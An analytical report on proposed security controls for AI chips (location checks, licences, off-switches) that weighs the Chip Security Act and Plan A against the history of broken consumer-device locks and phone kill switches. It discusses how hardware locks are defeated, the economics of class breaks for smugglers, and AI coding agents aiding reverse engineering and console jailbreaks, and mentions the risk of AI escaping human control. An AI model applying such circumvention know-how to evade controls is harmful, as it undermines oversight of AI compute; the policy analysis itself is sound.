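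Castro worries most about how foreign buyers would respond. American officials have objected to Chinese-made cars, port cranes and drones, partly because China might be able to access or disable them remotely. Castro expects other governments, including close allies, to feel the same about data centres that Washington could shut down. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) also warns of damage to global trust in American chips. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but argues that a government mandate would look like growing American control over the technology.

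The opponents object to different things. Castro objects to licences that could leave a chip useless, but considers a limit on how many chips can work together "significantly less controversial". The trade association opposes "blanket mandates". Nvidia said that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", and defended monitoring tools that customers use knowingly.

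Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since it sells the chips and would have to build whatever Congress required. That doesn't make its security argument wrong, but it is a reason to discount its predictions about lost sales. Nvidia's practice has also changed, and it now presents Fleet Intelligence as an aid to government audits. The tool only reports on chips, so requiring it is consistent with the company's rejection of kill switches, but it will no longer be optional for the overseas neoclouds that fall under the requirement. The Act doesn't call for an off-switch either, so the main remaining difference between Nvidia and the Act's supporters is whether the law or the company should decide who must accept checks.

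### AI chips as a different case

The supporters' argument runs as follows:

1. AI chips are expensive industrial goods that a fairly small number of companies own, and governments already regulate such goods closely without making everyone else less free.
2. A location check reveals roughly where a chip is but cannot read the owner's data or stop the chip, so an honest owner loses almost nothing.
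3. Without such checks, a government must either restrict sales to whole regions or tolerate smuggling, and broad restrictions cost honest buyers more than a check would.
4. Smuggled chips can strengthen a hostile army, and uncontrolled AI development could end in catastrophe, so the stakes justify burdens that would be absurd for a home printer.
5. Therefore, the bad experiences of consumers are a poor reason to reject controls on AI chips.

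Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defended the comparison with other regulated industries in a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The post answers critics of *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Under *Plan A*, chip factories, companies that buy AI chips and the data centres that house them would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and somebody would have to be able to prove that the data centres were running the code they claimed. Eventually the chips would contain cryptographic software that let either government halt them.

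Alexander compares all this with American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors across the state can consult. Even so, a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14, and companies keep releasing new versions of controlled stimulants, though Alexander considers most of them pointless. He concedes that the rules cause doctors and patients a great deal of trouble through extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages. But people who have nothing to do with these drugs hardly notice the rules. He thinks chip factories would be even easier to regulate, because there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies.

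Alexander presents his figures as guesses. The rules might raise the price of AI chips by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year. The rules might also move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile to about the 95th among American industries in how annoying it is to work in. In a footnote, he gives three estimates of that change: his own, from the 40th percentile to the 75th; a chip expert's, from the 20th to the 95th; and the AI model Claude Fable's, from the 60th to the 97th.

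The medicine comparison supports registration and inspection better than it supports a tether. Nobody can control a Xanax tablet remotely once the pharmacist has handed it over, so the rules on medicines offer no experience of a remote shutdown by a government. The comparison also weakens the idea that only a few large firms would bear the burden, because much of the trouble Alexander describes falls on patients with valid prescriptions. Their equivalents in AI would be the researchers and businesses that rent chips, who might have to wait while a data centre sorted out its permits.

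Alexander also accepts that the gap between AI chips and consumer devices might not last. An H100 costs about $40,000, and *Plan A* estimates that training one frontier model without such chips would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. If production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its present level, which at current growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s, *Plan A* would put it under a cap-and-trade system, redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI, or both. Redesigning a laptop chip so that it cannot run one kind of program is very close to what Doctorow warned about.

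The argument that honest owners lose nothing comes mostly from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act. In *The Chip Security Act*, the group describes a location check that is accurate to about 50 miles and runs separately from the owner's work, as temperature monitoring does. Companies would hold the location data and tell the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The group also points out that operators already record each chip's power consumption, which could reveal far more, including when a company trains its models.

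Two of the group's claims go too far. It says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, when the Act only declines to require them. It also quotes Nvidia as saying that user-controlled software features are not backdoors, but omits the word "optional" from the start of Nvidia's sentence. The omission matters because the Act would let the government make location checks compulsory. Owners could not then have the full control over the software that the group says they would, because smugglers would use it to switch off the checks.

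Supporters' best answer to the complaint about burdens is that, without checks, the United States must choose between broad restrictions and smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that restrictions on whole regions push buyers towards Chinese chips, while unchecked exports feed smuggling networks. With checks, the United States could sell more chips to trustworthy customers. Six companies told congressional leaders in a letter that the Act would bring "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions", according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Martin reports that Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, complained that properly vetted customers there face "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the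 recent American rules on remote access. But Rudometkin said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval.

Dorsey's pizza comparison is a weaker argument. A delivery app tracks the pizza only until the customer has it, whereas a location check on a chip begins to matter only after delivery and may continue for as long as the chip works. Dorsey is more persuasive on security, where she accepts that perfect protection may be impossible and asks only that circumvention become harder, more expensive and easier to detect.

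Supporters cite two kinds of danger, which justify different controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses China's use of American chips in its armed forces and in the surveillance of Uyghurs. Checks on exported chips would address those uses. Alexander worries that AI systems will escape human control, or that one company or government will use AI to take power. A halt could prevent these outcomes only if it also covered American data centres. So someone could accept the case for location checks and still reject the off-switch in *Plan A*.

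### The record as a design guide

Conditional supporters argue as follows:

1. Governments cannot enforce export rules on chips they lose sight of, and some simple mechanisms could give them useful information at an acceptable cost.
2. Every mechanism will have flaws, so none should be the only safeguard.
3. Much of the harm that tethers do depends on choices that designers and lawmakers could make differently, such as what the control can do and who operates it.
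4. A stronger control does more damage when it fails or when somebody abuses it, so it needs better security and firmer limits before anyone relies on it.
5. Therefore, governments should start with the weakest control that serves the purpose, combine it with other safeguards, and add stronger controls only after testing them.

Two think-tank reports from January 2024 did much to start the debate. In RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues looked for technical features that would justify exempting chips from export controls. As Castro describes the proposals, a limit on communication between chips would let companies export game consoles and small clusters that nobody could assemble into a supercomputer. RAND's other mechanism, offline licensing, would let an authoriser refuse new permits to chips that a buyer had resold to a Chinese firm. Both were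 meant to complement export controls, not replace them. The CNAS report added hardware that could help an outside party verify how much computation, or which dataset, went into a training run. An operator that refused to report could lose its licence renewals. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the RAND report, also wrote a post that year about the limits of such mechanisms.

More recent work has focused on location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds that timing checks in software are feasible and fairly cheap. It suggests combining them with a central chip registry, since a chip's location is most useful to a regulator who also knows where the chip should be. CSET favours ping-based checks backed by physical inspections, but warns that the shortcomings of such checks have received too little attention.

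How well two checks work together depends on how they are combined. Suppose, for illustration, that a location check misses 30% of diverted chips and that an inspector overlooks half of the diverted chips at any site visited. If inspectors visited every site regardless of the location results, and the two kinds of error were unrelated, only 15% of diverted chips would escape both checks. In CSET's design, inspectors would investigate leads from the location checks. If they went nowhere else, they would find half of the 70% that the checks had flagged, and 65% of diverted chips would escape. This costs far less than visiting every site, and it protects honest owners from false alarms because an inspector visits before anyone is accused. But it catches fewer smugglers, so a government has to decide whether it would rather risk missing smugglers or wrongly accusing honest owners.

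The proposals for limiting the controller are also fairly concrete. CSET recommends letting companies choose how to verify location during a testing period, after which the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could mandate the best methods. One body would then be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. A certified third party would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. With tethered consumer devices, the company that runs the servers usually also profits from what the servers do.

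Conditional supporters disagree about how flexible the hardware should be. According to *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, flexible mechanisms could verify many kinds of AI activity without much extra work for each, while narrow ones might be easier to build and more desirable. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes flexible hardware, and its appendix discusses rules that would control how developers share and deploy results, require evaluations, and compel disclosure. Flexible hardware might save governments from replacing millions of chips whenever the rules changed. It would also let a controller easily extend its power, which is the opponents' complaint about tethers in general.

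Much else is unresolved. O'Gara and colleagues list tamper resistance against state-level attackers, protection for chip owners' trade secrets, and compatibility with the many ways developers connect their chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), asks whether technical controls can replace institutional enforcement and whether they would preserve trust in American technology.

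The argument depends most on the claim that design choices cause the harm. A different operator and a rule about shutdowns would help if owners suffer mainly because a company runs its servers carelessly or shuts them down to save money. But if anyone with such power will eventually misuse it, a better design would only postpone the problem.

### Where the views agree

Nobody in this debate now denies that chips are being smuggled. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had earlier said there was "no evidence" of chip diversion, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). CSET calls diversion "indisputable", though its exact volume is unknown. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen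 Huang* (2026), Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to help counter smuggling but said that no company could stop it alone.

Inspecting chips in person also has wide support. Nvidia says it will continue to check products at customers' sites. CSET recommends inspections, the Chip Security Act lists audits among its options, and *Plan A* proposes inspections of factories and data centres. Even Hoefer, who thinks location tracking is a mirage, wants better verification of how customers use their chips. Staffing is part of the difficulty. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the resources of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau as extremely constrained.

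Secret access also has no defenders. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia's slogan against backdoors, kill switches and spyware, and replies that it doesn't want them in chips either. The remaining dispute is whether a control becomes acceptable once the owner knows about it. Even a customer who knows all about a compulsory check may have no way to refuse it except by buying another company's chips.

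Even people who want controls on AI chips disagree about off-switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund opposes kill switches, the CNAS report proposed licences that could lock a chip, and Alexander defends a halt that either of two governments could call.

### Six disputed questions

The three views disagree on six questions about which consumer devices offer evidence. The writers state some of the predictions in the table explicitly, and the rest follow from their premises.

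| Question | Opponents predict | Supporters predict | Conditional supporters predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do technical locks hold against people who possess the device? | No. Determined owners will break or deceive them. | Well enough. A check only has to make evasion harder and easier to notice. | For a while and against ordinary attackers. Resisting a state needs much better protection against tampering. |
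| Do remote controls deter theft and diversion? | Very little. Smugglers will adapt and hide behind intermediaries. | Yes. Smuggling becomes riskier when a missing chip raises an alarm. | To some extent, if inspectors follow up the leads. |
| How do tethers affect owners who have done nothing wrong? | Faults, false alarms and attacks will hurt them, sometimes dangerously. | Hardly at all, if the control only reports a location. Large firms can absorb the paperwork. | It depends on whether the chip keeps working when the control fails. |
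| Do controllers use the power beyond its stated purpose? | Yes. A power that exists will attract new uses. | Seldom, if the mechanism can do only one thing and companies keep the data. | Often, unless the design and the operator's duties prevent it. |
| How do buyers, publics and foreign governments react? | They lose trust and move to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. | Buyers accept checks that bring faster approval and wider access to chips. | It depends on how intrusive the control is and who runs it. |
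| Can design and law bind whoever holds the control? | Not reliably. A later law or software update can remove the limits. | Yes, through ordinary regulation or an agreement that gives each side a check on the other. | Partly, if independent operators or several governments share the power. |

The same evidence may matter more for some purposes than for others. A lock that a well-equipped laboratory can break in a month may still frustrate a smuggler who has to move thousands of chips quickly, but it would be of little use for verifying an agreement with a state that owns such laboratories. Similarly, evidence of consumer devices that stopped working by mistake matters much more for licences and off-switches, which can stop a chip, than for location checks.

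Whether anyone can bind the controller probably matters most to conditional supporters. If no one can, they lose much of their case for licences and off-switches, though they could still defend a check that only reports a chip's location. Supporters of *Plan A* would have trouble too. Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could enact the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as its ban on training new models whose weights anyone can download, and drop the parts meant to spread power.

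## Whether technical locks hold against people who possess the device

Nearly every consumer-device lock that people badly wanted to break has eventually failed. This mostly supports opponents of controls on AI chips, who expect determined owners to defeat any lock on hardware they possess. But some locks failed within weeks and others lasted more than a decade. A control on AI chips that held for several years could still be useful, because chips lose much of their value in that time.

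The damage from a failure depends largely on whether it is a class break, meaning that a single flaw defeats the protection on every device of a model. After a class break, other people can reuse the first attacker's work with little effort. Otherwise, attackers have to repeat most of the work on each device.

### The record

| Device and lock | Time until the first public break | Who broke it | Class break? | Could the maker repair it? |
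|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption | About 3 years (1996–1999) | Hobbyists | Yes, for the whole format | No |
| HDCP, which encrypts video between a player and a screen | About 10 years (2000–2010) | An unknown person, who published the master key | Yes, for the first generation | Only with a new version in new devices |
| PlayStation 3, block on unapproved software | About 4 years (2006–2010) | Independent researchers | Yes | Partly, through updates |
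| Nintendo Switch, block on unapproved software | About 13 months (2017–2018) | Several independent groups | Yes | Only in newly made consoles |
| Nvidia RTX 3060, limit on cryptocurrency mining | Under 3 weeks (2021) | Nvidia, by accident | Yes, though some checks still worked | No |
| Later Nvidia cards, same limit | About a year (2021–2022) | NiceHash, a mining-software company | Yes, for most cards | A revised limit on new cards lasted less than five months |
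| Tesla cars, paid features | About 2 years (2021–2023) | University researchers | A shared flaw, but each car needs hands-on work | Not in cars already sold |
| Apple A12 and A13 chips, start-up protection | Nearly 8 and nearly 7 years (to 2026) | Security researchers | Yes | No |
| Xbox One, block on unapproved software | Over 12 years (2013–2026) | One researcher | Original model only, with hands-on work on each console | No |

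Each period in the table runs from when customers first received the lock to the first public break. Hobbyists and researchers usually publish their successes, partly for recognition. A smuggling ring or an intelligence agency would keep a break secret, so some of these locks may have failed earlier than is publicly known. The table also leaves out locks that nobody tried to break, because they go unreported.

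The two oldest locks failed because so many devices depended on the same secrets. Once a program for decrypting DVDs was circulating in 1999, the film industry could not change the discs and players that people already owned. After the HDCP master key was published, anyone could use it to generate valid keys for any device that used the system. Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed that the key was genuine.

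Researchers recovered a private key that Sony used to sign PlayStation 3 software, so the console accepted programs that Sony had never approved. The Switch had a flaw in start-up code permanently fixed in its processor, so no update could repair it. In June 2026, researchers published the same kind of flaw in two generations of Apple chips. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* that an attacker needs physical access to the device. According to TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026), some of the affected chips still run Apple's latest software.

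Tesla charges owners to unlock some features already built into the car, such as heated rear seats. Researchers from the Technical University of Berlin unlocked such features in 2023, but they had to work on the car's computer by hand. Few drivers would go to that trouble for heated seats, so Tesla can keep making money from the upgrade even though the lock has been broken.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

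The closest precedent for a lock on AI chips comes from Nvidia, which makes most of them. In early 2021, gamers could hardly find new graphics cards because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then rewarded computers for performing huge numbers of calculations. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced software that detected Ethereum mining on Nvidia's new RTX 3060 card and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia introduced a separate line of processors for miners the same day.

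An Nvidia representative had said that a "secure handshake" between the driver (the software that operates the card), the chip and its firmware would stop users from removing the card's mining limit, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*. The card went on sale on 25 February, and by 16 March two technology sites had confirmed that it could mine at full speed with a driver that Nvidia itself had released.

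The driver was a developer version from which Nvidia had mistakenly omitted part of the limiting code. The card accepted it because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) pointed out that the company could not stop people from passing on copies, and the driver had no expiry date. An unrestricted card could earn around $5 a day. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some of Nvidia's other checks still worked.

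The limit lasted longer on the cards that Nvidia began restricting in May 2021. At first, miners recovered about 70% of full speed, and they could use a card's whole capacity only by mining two currencies at once. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reports that NiceHash announced a full bypass for some cards in May 2022. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* describes a test in which one high-end card went from 85–88 million to 117 million calculations a second, though some owners of other models saw no improvement.

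Nvidia had meanwhile put a revised limiter on two cards launched in 2022. NiceHash recovered 90% of their speed by 19 May of that year, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022). Ethereum stopped using miners that September. A new Nvidia driver removed the limit in October, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). The limit therefore slowed miners on most of the later cards for about a year, and they could use the full bypass for only four months.

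For AI chips, the accident of March 2021 is more worrying than the later bypasses because nobody had to steal a key or forge a signature. However strong the cryptography, a chip that accepts everything its maker has signed will also accept what the maker signed by mistake. An expiry date would have limited the damage, which is an argument for permits that have to be renewed. The trick of mining two currencies at once suggests a weakness in any control that has to recognise what a chip is computing, because owners can change the computation.

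The precedent is limited, though, because Nvidia lost little when the limiter failed. It designed the limiter to steer cards towards gamers, but it sold the cards either way. A company that faced heavy penalties for a failure would presumably check its drivers more carefully before releasing them.

### Why some locks lasted

The Xbox One is the best evidence that a lock can hold for a long time. Microsoft released the console in 2013, and the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the first public break of its hardware protection at a conference in March 2026. Pure Xbox (2026) notes that hackers had broken many other consoles while shops were still selling them.

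One reason for the difference is that Microsoft planned for parts of the protection to fail. According to the summary of Gaasedelen's RE//verse talk, *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the company protected each layer of software separately and kept changing the keys, so an attacker who broke one version could not decrypt or run the next. The only critical code outside this arrangement was the small start-up program etched into the processor.

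Gaasedelen eventually succeeded in attacking that program. He had to build his own instruments to observe the chip, according to TechSpot. Schneier (2026) notes in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* that Microsoft cannot repair the flaw with an update. But the lock lasted longer than Microsoft needed it to, because the company had already moved on to newer consoles. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes the break as complex, limited to the original model and impractical for widespread use.

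The Xbox One was well engineered, but it probably also resisted attack because hobbyists had less need to break it. From 2016, Microsoft let owners run programs they had written themselves. Sony, by contrast, let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux but withdrew the option in April 2010, and researchers broke the console by the end of that year. Something similar may have happened to the PlayStation 5. People had been trying to break it for years, but according to *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026), their efforts became "supercharged" after Sony said it would stop making discs for new games by 2028. By October 2026, players with modified consoles were pirating thousands of games.

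A lock can also last a long time because few people care to break it. *Modder Finally Defeats Sony's Legendary 26-Year-Old PS2 Security Chip* (Leong, September 2026) reports that a hobbyist defeated one of the last secure components of the PlayStation 2 after four years of work. Pirates had been playing copied games by other means since the console's early years, so there was little money in attacking the chip. By contrast, every owner of a restricted card stood to earn more without the mining limiter, and a software company could win customers by removing it.

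AI chips would attract a few attackers with a great deal to gain. A console maker can tolerate a broken lock because, as Barr says, the vast majority of players don't have the time or patience to modify a console. That does little to help a government keep AI chips from a smuggling network, which may hold thousands of chips and needs only one competent team to unlock them all. The Xbox One's twelve years are therefore a poor guide to how long the same engineering would protect a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars.

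### The law behind weak locks

Some consumer locks survive because breaking them is illegal. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits people from circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and from dealing in tools for doing so. Congress wanted to protect films, music and similar works. But the software in a tractor or a refrigerator is copyrighted too, so manufacturers can use the law to defend locks that have little to do with piracy.

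The consumer group Public Knowledge (2023) and several repair organisations described the law's effects in a court brief opposing it. An independent mechanic can fit a new transmission to a John Deere tractor, but the software will not let the tractor drive out of the shop. Someone with the right skills could probably remove such a lock, but a company that openly sold a tool for this to every repair shop would risk lawsuits and criminal charges. The lock only has to stop farmers who cannot find or make a tool, and the law keeps that group large by deterring such sales.

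In 2021 the US Copyright Office expanded the exemptions that let people bypass locks for repairs, so that they cover consumer devices in general and medical devices, but it refused to permit modifications, according to *An Emergent Legal Right to Repair Electronic Devices* in Communications of the ACM. The exemptions lapse unless the government renews them every three years.

Section 1201 may not protect a control on AI chips. The same article describes a case from the mid-2000s in which the data-storage company StorageTek sued an independent repair firm for bypassing a password on StorageTek's machines. A federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the repair firm, partly because Congress had meant the law to prevent copyright infringement and nothing the firm did risked piracy. An owner who disabled a chip's location check without copying any software could try the same defence. A government that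 wanted to punish tampering would be safer writing a separate offence into its export laws.

Even if breaking a chip's lock were clearly an offence, the law would do little to stop a foreign state. American law can deter people abroad who have something to lose in the United States. Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, said in 2001 that he had broken HDCP but would not publish his results, because he often travelled to America and feared prosecution. Staff at a government laboratory who attack chips on official orders have no such worry, and their own courts will not punish them. Smugglers already risk prison for breaking export laws, so a copyright charge would add little. Smuggled chips would therefore lose some of the legal protection that keeps weak consumer locks in use.

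Ferguson's silence also carried a risk, because HDCP stayed in use for another nine years before the master key appeared in public, and anybody who had found the same weakness privately could have used it in that time. Public Knowledge makes a similar complaint about copy-protection software that the record company Sony BMG put on two million CDs in 2005. The software hid inside buyers' computers and opened them to other malicious programs, and Public Knowledge argues in its brief that the law exposed the researchers who investigated it to criminal charges. If governments relied on locks in AI chips, they would need outsiders to look for flaws and report them early, so a law that scared those people off would make the locks less safe.

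### What AI changes

Much of the effort of attacking a device used to go into understanding how it works. *You Bought It, They Bricked It* (Jack Tigar Humphries, July 2026) describes an experiment on how far AI can reduce that effort. Apple no longer makes its AirPort wireless routers, and owners can configure them only with an Apple program that Apple will not support on its next operating systems. The program and the routers communicate through an encrypted protocol that Apple never documented.

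Humphries had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write a replacement. Codex compared its program's behaviour with that of Apple's original over about 870 rounds, correcting the differences as it went. It recovered two versions of the protocol, and Humphries confirmed that the new program worked on six router models with four firmware versions. He estimates that repeating the procedure would take four to five days of human work, whereas he would expect manual analysis to take months. The first attempt took longer because he had to develop the procedure along the way.

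The work still needed a person who knew what to look for. Codex once judged two command sequences equivalent, but a router rejected the one Codex chose. Humphries had to buy four more devices when the program failed on an older model, and sometimes had to reset routers by hand after Codex left them unusable.

The experiment did not test the kind of lock that matters most for AI chips, one that requires the vendor's authorization. The replacement program can install new firmware on a router, but only firmware that Apple has signed. Humphries argues that if a device requires the vendor's credentials or remote attestation, an owner who understands its protocol still lacks the authority to operate it. He did not test this claim, but the logic is sound. An AI system could help a smuggler learn exactly how a chip requests a new permit, but the smuggler still could not sign one.

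A smuggler might not need to sign a permit if AI could find a flaw that makes the chip ignore the signature. Early signs of this have appeared in games consoles. The Nintendo Switch 2 went on sale in June 2025, and sixteen months later somebody had reportedly broken its protection with help from Codex, although with limitations (Mirchandani, 2026, *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do*). Barr describes amateurs with AI tools "tearing apart the idea of consoles being locked-down hardware".

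Chip designers can also use AI to search for flaws, and they can do it before anyone else sees the design. But they have to finish before the factory makes the chip, while attackers can keep trying with better tools for as long as the chip is worth having. A flaw in permanent circuitry that the tools of 2027 can't find may be easy to find with those of 2030, so the periods in the table probably overstate how long new locks of the same quality will hold.

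### How well AI chips would resist

Most security features in data-centre chips are designed to protect one cloud customer from another, or a customer from the cloud company's software, rather than to resist someone who physically possesses the chip. Ansari quotes a RAND report that found the features in Nvidia's H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access and inexpensive equipment could defeat the secure enclaves of leading data-centre processors.

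Ansari sorts the likely attackers into three groups:

- Commercial firms that want to avoid fees or reporting duties would mostly look for flaws in software. Signed firmware and a properly enforced secure boot could stop many of them.
- Well-funded groups outside government could also attack the hardware, but only on selected chips.
- States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits. Even for them, treating thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive.

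A state that can reach the supply chain has a cheaper option. It could prepare a class break in advance by inserting a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, which could affect a whole production run. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from governments.

Ansari also doubts that Petrie's design, which puts thousands of separate licence checks on each chip, leaves enough room for protection against physical attacks. Experience with payment cards suggests that each check would need more than Petrie's 40,000 transistors. This problem looks solvable, because even if each check were three times as large, 10,000 of them would use only about 1.5% of an H100's transistors. Designing and testing the extra protection would be harder than finding space for it.

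RAND researchers examined the wider problem in a working paper based partly on 18 interviews with experts. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, conclude that checks built into chips, and checks by devices attached to them, will probably be possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress. They list the problems that remain, including these:

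- confirming that a finished chip matches its published design, with nothing added at the factory;
- producing openly reviewed designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection, and persuading the makers of leading chips to adopt them;
- verifying which program a chip is running when its owner is trying to disguise it;
- detecting code and data that somebody has prepared in order to fool a partial repeat of a training run;
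- building server enclosures that resist tampering.

Existing chips may be too insecure to rely on, in which case governments would have to replace them or attach outside devices. Baker and colleagues suggest that existing data centres could be fitted with devices that intercept traffic between chips or measure the chips' power use. These devices could be designed for security from the start, and a broken one would be easier to replace than a processor. They also propose whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, none of which needs a lock.

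Location checks fail if someone extracts a chip's private key and uses it in another machine. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its physical characteristics instead. Manufacturing variations make chips of the same model differ slightly, and these differences are much harder to copy than a key. In small tests, their method recognised previously measured chips with up to 100% accuracy.

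Small tests cannot reveal rare errors, which would matter in a system that covered millions of chips. Suppose the method mistook one chip for another in one comparison out of 10,000. A smuggler with 10,000 other chips to choose from could expect to find about one that passed for a particular missing chip. The fingerprint would also have to stay recognisable as the chip aged and its temperature changed, and the server would need some assurance that the measurement was live and not a recording.

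### When breaking a lock pays

Ansari proposes that a breakable lock on AI chips is sufficient if breaking it costs commercial and non-state attackers more than obeying the rules. Whether a lock meets that standard depends on how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips.

Let *F* be the fixed cost of finding a way to break a particular model, *c* the further cost of applying it to each chip, and *v* the profit a smuggler makes on each working chip before paying for either. Breaking the lock on *n* chips then pays if

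*n* × (*v* − *c*) > *F*

The smuggler breaks even at *F* / (*v* − *c*) chips if *v* is larger than *c*, but loses more with every additional chip if *c* is larger.

Suppose the profit is $20,000 per chip, half the $40,000 price that Scott Alexander gives for an H100. Petrie's main goal is to stop the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, so the last column uses that number. The attack costs are invented for illustration.

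| Type of break | Fixed cost | Cost per chip | Chips needed to break even | Result for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class break | $10 million | $100 | About 500 | $189 million profit |
| Class break, ten times harder to find | $100 million | $100 | About 5,000 | $99 million profit |
| Chip by chip | $10 million | $15,000 | 2,000 | $40 million profit |
| Chip by chip, more expensive | $10 million | $25,000 | No number is enough | $60 million loss |

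In this example, the lock still fails if a class break is ten times harder to find. The fixed cost would have to exceed $199 million before smuggling 10,000 chips became unprofitable, and the secret project Petrie has in mind has a budget of about $1 billion. Adding $10,000 to the cost per chip is far more effective because the smuggler must pay it for every chip.

Petrie's design is meant to raise that cost. An attacker would have to disable more than half of the checks on a chip without damaging the circuits beside them. With 10,000 checks on a chip and $20,000 to gain, the attack stops being profitable once each check costs about $4 to defeat. If the attack ruins one chip in four, the attacker also loses about $13,000 worth of hardware for each chip that survives.

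Even with many separate locks, a class break is possible. If all the checks shared a design flaw, discovering it might open them all, and anyone who stole the authoriser's private key could issue valid permits for every chip. Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of check on each chip and using different authorisation keys for different batches. With ten equal batches, one stolen key would unlock only a tenth of the chips, though this helps little if all ten keys are stored together.

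Delaying an attack can also make it unprofitable. If the smuggler's profit fell by 30% a year, in line with Alexander's estimate for the price of computing power, it would be $14,000 after one year, and an attack that cost $15,000 per chip would lose money. A class break at $100 per chip would still be profitable after two years for anyone with slightly more than 1,000 chips. A lock that has to be defeated chip by chip can therefore become a stronger economic deterrent over time, even as the technology for attacking it improves.

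The calculation applies best to smugglers who intend to sell the chips. A government that cannot buy advanced chips legally may value each one far above its market price. At $100,000 per chip, the most expensive attack in the table would pay for itself after 134 chips. If a control only reports a chip's location, the smuggler may not need to break anything, because a chip that stops reporting keeps computing and the controller learns only that it is missing.

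Against a state that has signed an agreement, Ansari therefore recommends a different standard, borrowed from nuclear inspections. The lock should be hard to break without leaving traces that an inspector can find later. Suppose a government has tampered with 1% of its declared chips. If inspectors examine 300 of them at random and always recognise tampering, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip. These inspections would not detect tampering on chips the government has not declared.

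## Whether remote controls deter theft and diversion

A lock that some people can break may still deter theft if most thieves cannot sell what they steal. Smartphones are the best test of this because thieves stole so many of them and Apple introduced a kill switch several months before its main rival did.

### Phone thefts after Activation Lock

Thieves stole smartphones from about 1.6 million Americans in 2012 and 3.1 million in 2013, according to Consumer Reports figures published by eWeek. In September 2013, Apple introduced Activation Lock, which stops anyone from setting up an erased iPhone without the owner's Apple password. Owners had to turn it on themselves until September 2014, when Apple made it the default.

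Minnesota passed the first state law on phone kill switches in May 2014, but MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014) noted that it doesn't require one. A phone only has to come with "antitheft functionality" or be able to download it. California's law, signed that August, was stricter. It required new phones to let owners lock and erase them remotely, with the feature already switched on (Kopytoff, 2014, *Smartphone thieves, meet California’s kill switch*). Both laws took effect in July 2015. They became national rules in practice because manufacturers had no plans to make separate phones for particular states, according to PhoneArena's *As new kill-switch bill becomes law in California*.

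Thefts began to fall well before then, so the early figures mostly reflect Apple's feature and not the legislation.

| City | Apple thefts, first months | Samsung thefts, same months | iPhone thefts, 2013 to 2014 | All phone thefts, 2013 to 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Down 19% | Up more than 40% | Down 25% | Down 16% |
| San Francisco | Down 38% | Up 12% | Down 40% | Down 27% |
| London | Down 24% | Up 3% | No separate figure | Down by about half |

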